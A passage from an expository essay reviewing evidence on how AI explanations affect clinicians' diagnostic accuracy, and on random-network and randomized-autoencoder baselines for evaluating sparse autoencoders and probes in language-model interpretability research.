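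Six radiologists at University Hospital Ulm took part. Four were senior, with over nine years of experience, and two were assistant physicians with three years or less. The radiologists judged 36 nodules: 12 with only the model's malignancy prediction, 12 with attribute scores added, and 12 with both scores and prototypes. The model was wrong on half the nodules in each set.

When the model was right, the radiologists judged malignancy better with more explanation. When it was wrong, they did worst with the full explanation, while scores alone made little difference. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise with more explanation, but their confidence in right ones stayed about the same.

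This evidence is weak because each set contained only six wrong predictions, so the six radiologists gave 36 ratings for each type of explanation, and some sets may have contained harder nodules than others. The radiologists also saw one flat slice of each scan, without the patient's history or their usual viewing software. Gallée and colleagues suggest that this made them less sure of themselves and easier to influence. They cite Papenmeier and colleagues to support the link between explanation and confidence, although explanations did not raise stated trust in that experiment. Still, the pattern matches what Bansal and colleagues found among crowd workers, and these participants were specialists, most of whom assessed lung nodules every day.

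Five of the six said the attribute scores rather helped them judge malignancy, and three said the same about the prototypes. Ratings like these are a poor guide to whether a method is safe. Arun and colleagues cite another study in which eye specialists rated guided backpropagation highly.

### Cases where explanations helped, or did no harm

Some experiments have had more encouraging results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a preregistered trial in which 101 physicians diagnosed radiology cases either without help or with advice from a language model, given as a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, which summarizes what appears to be the same trial, reports that the step-by-step version led to the most accurate diagnoses. The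 researchers left the model's errors in the advice, so the gain didn't come just from showing physicians correct answers. But higher average accuracy doesn't rule out greater overreliance on wrong advice, and each group had at most 30 physicians.

Other positive results come from tests with correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI was right, and the researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have had a different effect. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* limits the claim in its title to correct advice. These studies show that explanations can help doctors accept good advice, especially outside their specialty, but they cannot show whether the same doctors would also accept bad advice more readily.

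Saliency maps may help clinicians only a little even when they do no harm. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with a prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction and to 88.5 per cent with the map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons always saw the map last, after considering the scan twice, so even that small gain may not have come from the map.

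### Should a hospital demand explanations?

These doubts led Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam to caution regulators and hospitals against requiring explanations for models in clinical use. Their 2021 paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argues that current techniques fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Internal validation measures a model's performance on new patients from the source that supplied the training data, and external validation uses patients from elsewhere.

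*Beware explanations from AI in health care* makes a similar argument about regulation. Many of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved are black boxes. In practice, requiring an explanation for such a device means adding a second method that tries to explain the black box after the fact.

Validation has a clear advantage when nobody suspects a fault. If a network relies on a tag that one hospital puts on its X-rays, testing it at a hospital without the tag will show a drop in accuracy, even if nobody has thought of tags.

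External validation can't reveal a fault that every hospital shares. If doctors everywhere miss heart failure in women, a model that reproduces their mistake will match the recorded diagnoses at every site. Checking results separately for men and women won't reveal the fault either, as long as the recorded diagnoses are wrong. Researchers could look for it without a saliency map by comparing the predictions with a more accurate diagnosis or, if the model takes the patient's recorded sex as an input, by changing only that input and seeing whether the prediction changes.

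Defenders of interpretable AI object that a model can be accurate on a test set without benefiting patients, because a doctor has to understand, accept and act on its output, and each step can go wrong. They argue that a less accurate but more interpretable system may sometimes lead to better health than a more accurate black box, and that always preferring accuracy could therefore lead to deaths. This is a fair objection to validating a model in isolation. Clinicians did worse with the biased model, which shows how much depends on how people use AI advice.

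But the objection supports interpretable models more than it supports saliency maps of black-box models. Arun and colleagues also mention this option, citing Rudin's view that high-stakes decisions should be made with models that are interpretable by design, and that such models need not be less accurate. The Ulm results suggest that even these models can make doctors too confident. The two sides could agree to test the doctor and the model together, with some wrong predictions included. Explanations would be justified if they improved decisions in such a test. Otherwise, doctors' preference for them is a weak reason to require them.

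### From vignettes to practice

Most of the evidence on clinicians comes from invented or selected cases on a screen. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* points out that a clinician at the bedside can also see skin changes and signs of distress, and can examine the patient. That information could help doctors catch bad advice they would miss in a vignette. Some participants also rush through questionnaires, whereas a doctor with a real patient has more reason to be careful. Both differences suggest that vignettes may exaggerate overreliance.

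The frequency of errors could have the opposite effect. Half of the AI-assisted vignettes in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment came from a biased model, and the model in Ulm was wrong on half of the nodules, although its reported accuracy is 93 per cent. Doctors may be less alert to mistakes from a system that is nearly always right. They may also have less time for each image than a volunteer does. But rare errors harm fewer patients in total, so the loss measured in a vignette study can't be taken as the expected loss in a hospital.

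The trials don't show which of these effects is larger. The review that described the neurosurgeons judged only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) to have a low risk of bias, and those eight include surveys as well as experiments and prospective deployments. Both groups in a randomized vignette study face the same artificial conditions, so the difference between explained and unexplained advice is more likely to hold in practice than the exact percentages. In those comparisons, image explanations have not reliably protected clinicians from a bad model's errors.

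## Do random baselines expose the same problem in language-model interpretability?

In the experiments on people, doctors, data scientists and crowd workers judged the explanations. Researchers who study the inside of language models often have tens of thousands of explanations, too many for people to read, so they use a second language model to evaluate them. An explanation can also pass this evaluation when it has little to do with anything the first model learned.

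### From activations to features

A language model starts by turning each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer adds its output to these numbers, and the running total is called the residual stream. A single number inside the network is hard to interpret because it may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than it has numbers, with each feature stored as a direction (a combination of numbers) and only a few features active at once.

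A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that tries to recover those features. For a list x of n activations, it computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The entries of z are called latents, and there are many more than n of them. The function f sets most of them to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest (a TopK autoencoder). Each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec, and x̂ is the weighted sum of the active latents' directions plus a constant. Training minimizes the difference between x̂ and x.

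Suppose n = 2 and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can write the activation (1.2, 1.6) as 2 times the third direction, so only one latent is active. If that latent is active only on contracts and court rulings, a researcher might call it a "legal language" feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features this way from a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the usual kind of language model.

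Automatic interpretation then goes as follows:

1. Find the passages on which a latent is most active.
2. Have a language model read them and write a short description, such as "legal terms".
3. Give a language model the description and a set of passages, and have it predict where the latent is active.
4. Score the description by how well the predictions match the latent's real activity.

This is stricter than asking whether an explanation sounds convincing, because the description has to predict something, much as participants in Colin and colleagues' experiments had to predict a classifier's answers. But the description has to predict only the latent's activity, not the language model's output, and the judge reads the text and the description without seeing the network. A latent that responds only to the word "span" is easy to describe and predict, and such a latent can exist in any network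 that gives "span" its own embedding.

### Autoencoders for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea of the parameter randomization test to this procedure. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

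- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Random, including embeddings:** Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix. The noise has the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- **Random, excluding embeddings:** the same, except that the matrices that turn tokens into numbers and back keep their trained values.
- **Step 0:** the weights the model had before training began.
- **Control:** the trained model, but every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random embedding, so that "span" never looks the same twice.

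They trained separate autoencoders for different layers of each version, mostly on 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations, and 32 latents could be active at a time. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to describe and judge 100 randomly chosen latents per autoencoder. In the main scoring task, called fuzzing, the judge was given passages with some tokens marked and had to classify whether the marked tokens activated the latent. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

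For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. For the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained versions. The autoencoder also reconstructed the activations of trained and random versions about equally well.

Untrained networks scored well when their tokens had consistent embeddings, but in the control, a fully trained network without them scored near chance. The score therefore depended more on the regularity of the input than on training.

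One common measure does depend on what the language model can do. Researchers replace the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and record how much worse the model's predictions become. Heap and colleagues point out that this measure is meaningful only for a trained model, because a random network predicts badly with or without the reconstruction.

They tested one model family, mainly with one type of autoencoder and one judge, and they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. They first titled the paper *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The later title, which puts the fault in the metrics, fits the evidence better.

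### Why a random network has features to find

Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose that a list of activations is x = Dz + noise, where z contains a few active causes and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The causes z are the same, and only their directions have changed. In the two-number example, take W = [[1, −1], [2, 0.5]]. The third direction, (0.6, 0.8), becomes (−0.2, 1.6), and the activation (1.2, 1.6) becomes (−0.4, 3.2), which is still 2 times the third direction. An autoencoder trained on the new activations could find the same "legal language" latent, although W has nothing to do with law.

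The other explanation is that random layers create sparsity themselves. The researchers passed artificial data with a sparse structure, and Gaussian noise without one, through a small random network. Before this step, an autoencoder needed much less activity to reconstruct the sparse data than to reconstruct the noise, but afterwards the difference was small. Word embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

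Real transformers are more complicated than either toy model, and Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. Sparsity alone can't be enough, because people and language models can describe a latent only if it is active on recognizable text. The control suggests that, in a random network, this depends on consistent token embeddings.

### What an average score hides

Critics of the result mostly accepted the measurements and disputed what they meant. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter attributed the similar scores to latents that respond to a single token. These are the easiest to describe, and the commenter found three examples from random networks in the paper's appendix, all of this kind. The commenter had also found a latent in a trained model that tracked position in the text, and did not expect to find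 one like it in a random transformer.

Bricken and colleagues had already tested a model with random weights in 2023. Many of its features responded to single tokens such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable contexts, such as computer code, and they could not find interpretations of these that made much sense. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does. Automatic scores also distinguished trained from random weights in their one-layer model.

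An average can hide this difference. With invented numbers:

| | Single-token latents | Other latents | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 40%, scoring 0.95 | 60%, scoring 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Random network | 80%, scoring 0.95 | 20%, scoring 0.55 | 0.87 |

The random network gets the higher average, although its other latents are close to meaningless and the trained network's are not.

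Heap and colleagues tried to measure the difference with entropy, which Hedström and colleagues had applied to pixel scores. Here, entropy measures how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens in its most active passages. A latent that responds only to "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers have more abstract features. In the random models, entropy tended to be lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers.

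Entropy alone doesn't measure abstractness, because the control also had consistently high entropy. Its latents responded to many tokens for no describable reason. Only the trained model combined a good score with entropy that rose through the layers, so the score and entropy are useful together, though neither is enough alone.

The difference between trained and random models can also be clearer when the features of interest aren't tied to single tokens. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others on chess-playing transformers, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that rare words often correspond to concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. The input alone therefore produces less meaningful structure in a random chess network.

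A more recent measure is whether a latent stays active when someone rewords the text. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, using TopK autoencoders for GPT-2, an older language model. As they raised the number of latents allowed to be active from 32 to 128, the average chance that a rare latent stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497, even though reconstruction improved. Many of these latents were so close to the cutoff that a small change in the text let another latent displace them. This is another way a latent can look coherent on its best examples and still be unreliable.

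Paraphrasing might also help with the random-network problem, since a latent that responds only to the word "span" switches off when the paraphrase omits it. But some features of a trained model legitimately track wording, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so a low value doesn't prove that a latent is an artefact.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model fully trained and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. Their question was whether high scores require the autoencoder to have learned good features. They used three baselines:

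- **Frozen decoder:** the directions of the latents are random and never change. Training can adjust only when each latent is active.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights largely determine when each latent is active. Training adjusts the activation thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

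They trained these and ordinary autoencoders on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and measured explained variance, probing and causal editing. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Probing tests how well the single best latent predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing tries to change one fact without disturbing others, for example by copying latent values from "Tokyo" so that the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak. The causal editing score averages success at changing the fact and success at preserving the others.

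For one common type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma, the results were:

| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but they take the best baseline separately for each measure. No single baseline comes close to the fully trained autoencoders on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each condition had only three training runs, so the comparisons that showed no significant difference are weak evidence that the baselines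 perform equally well.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. If w₀ is a latent's starting direction and y is any direction at right angles to it, the latent can move to

w = 0.8w₀ + 0.6y

which satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with y. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a latent can learn a great deal within this limit. The researchers calculate that a true feature is almost certain to lie outside the permitted region, but a latent can point partly towards a feature without reaching it. The frozen decoder is a stricter test, and it did much worse on reconstruction and causal editing.

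The interpretability score was the judge's accuracy at predicting whether a latent was active in a passage. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained autoencoder 0.90, but descriptions concern when a latent is active, and both versions learned that freely. The relevant baseline is the frozen encoder, and only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7. The interpretability score therefore seems to be lower when the pattern of activity is random.

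Causal editing had a different problem, which is that it gave a broken autoencoder nearly the same score as a working one, so we can't learn much from it about the baselines in between. On Llama, one frozen-decoder baseline failed to train, explaining none of the variance and scoring 0.500 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained autoencoder. The causal editing score averages success at changing the fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that changes nothing would score 0.5.

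The best evidence against relying on reconstruction comes from artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When every feature was equally common, one type of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three types recovered 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones, although all four explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Real features are probably correlated, unlike these, but the experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features.

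Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and examining the gap on each measure separately. This advice is sound, and their results support it better than they support the claim that the baselines match.

### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the general case for such controls. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5 per cent error rate, about 50 out of 1,000 unrelated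 spots will pass the test by chance.

The paper reproduces the effect with a BERT language model whose weights are all random. Some of its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the individual correlations, but the probe's success is harder to dismiss because it isn't luck. Even random embeddings preserve information about which words appear in a review, so the probe can learn that words such as "terrible" indicate a negative review even though the network itself has learned nothing.

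Comparison with chance is therefore the wrong test. The paper proposes to run the same analysis on B random networks and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test needn't take much compute.

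Three experiments, each with 100 random networks, show what difference this makes. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin on every layer of the trained BERT, but they weren't statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable only at the middle layers. Probes for the latitude and longitude of place names did clearly better on the final layers of a small Pythia model than on random networks. Those random networks kept their trained embeddings, which already contained much of the geography, so the result concerns what the later layers add. A layer that doesn't beat the random networks may still contain the information, but the probe can't show that training put it there.

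*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls random controls a low bar, because several incompatible explanations may pass them. In one example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. Comparing them with random networks won't distinguish them, but setting A to 1 while X is 0 will, because the network then outputs 1 and the explanation that mentions only B wrongly predicts 0.

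### How far the comparison with saliency maps goes

Language-model interpretability needs the same control. A viewer's approval of a saliency map and a machine's score of 0.9 for a description are both hard to interpret until we know how often an untrained network would get the same result. But the methods fail for different reasons. Guided backpropagation mostly ignores the top layers because its backward rule removes the information that distinguishes classes. An autoencoder adapts to whichever network it gets, and what it finds in a random network may correctly describe structure that came from the text. The autoencoder's case is closer to Yona and Greenfeld's objection about digits on an empty background. Text itself is not the cause, since Integrated Gradients scores for a BERT classifier changed completely when its weights were randomized.

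The tests also compare different things. The weight test compares two maps of the same photograph, whereas Heap and colleagues mainly compared two sets of scores. Two autoencoders can get the same average score with entirely different features. A closer equivalent of the weight test would run both networks on the same text and check whether each latent in the trained network is active in the same places as some latent in the random one. A latent for "span" would probably have a match in almost any network. Latents without a match would be better candidates for something the model had learned, provided that they had a match in a second autoencoder trained on the same model.
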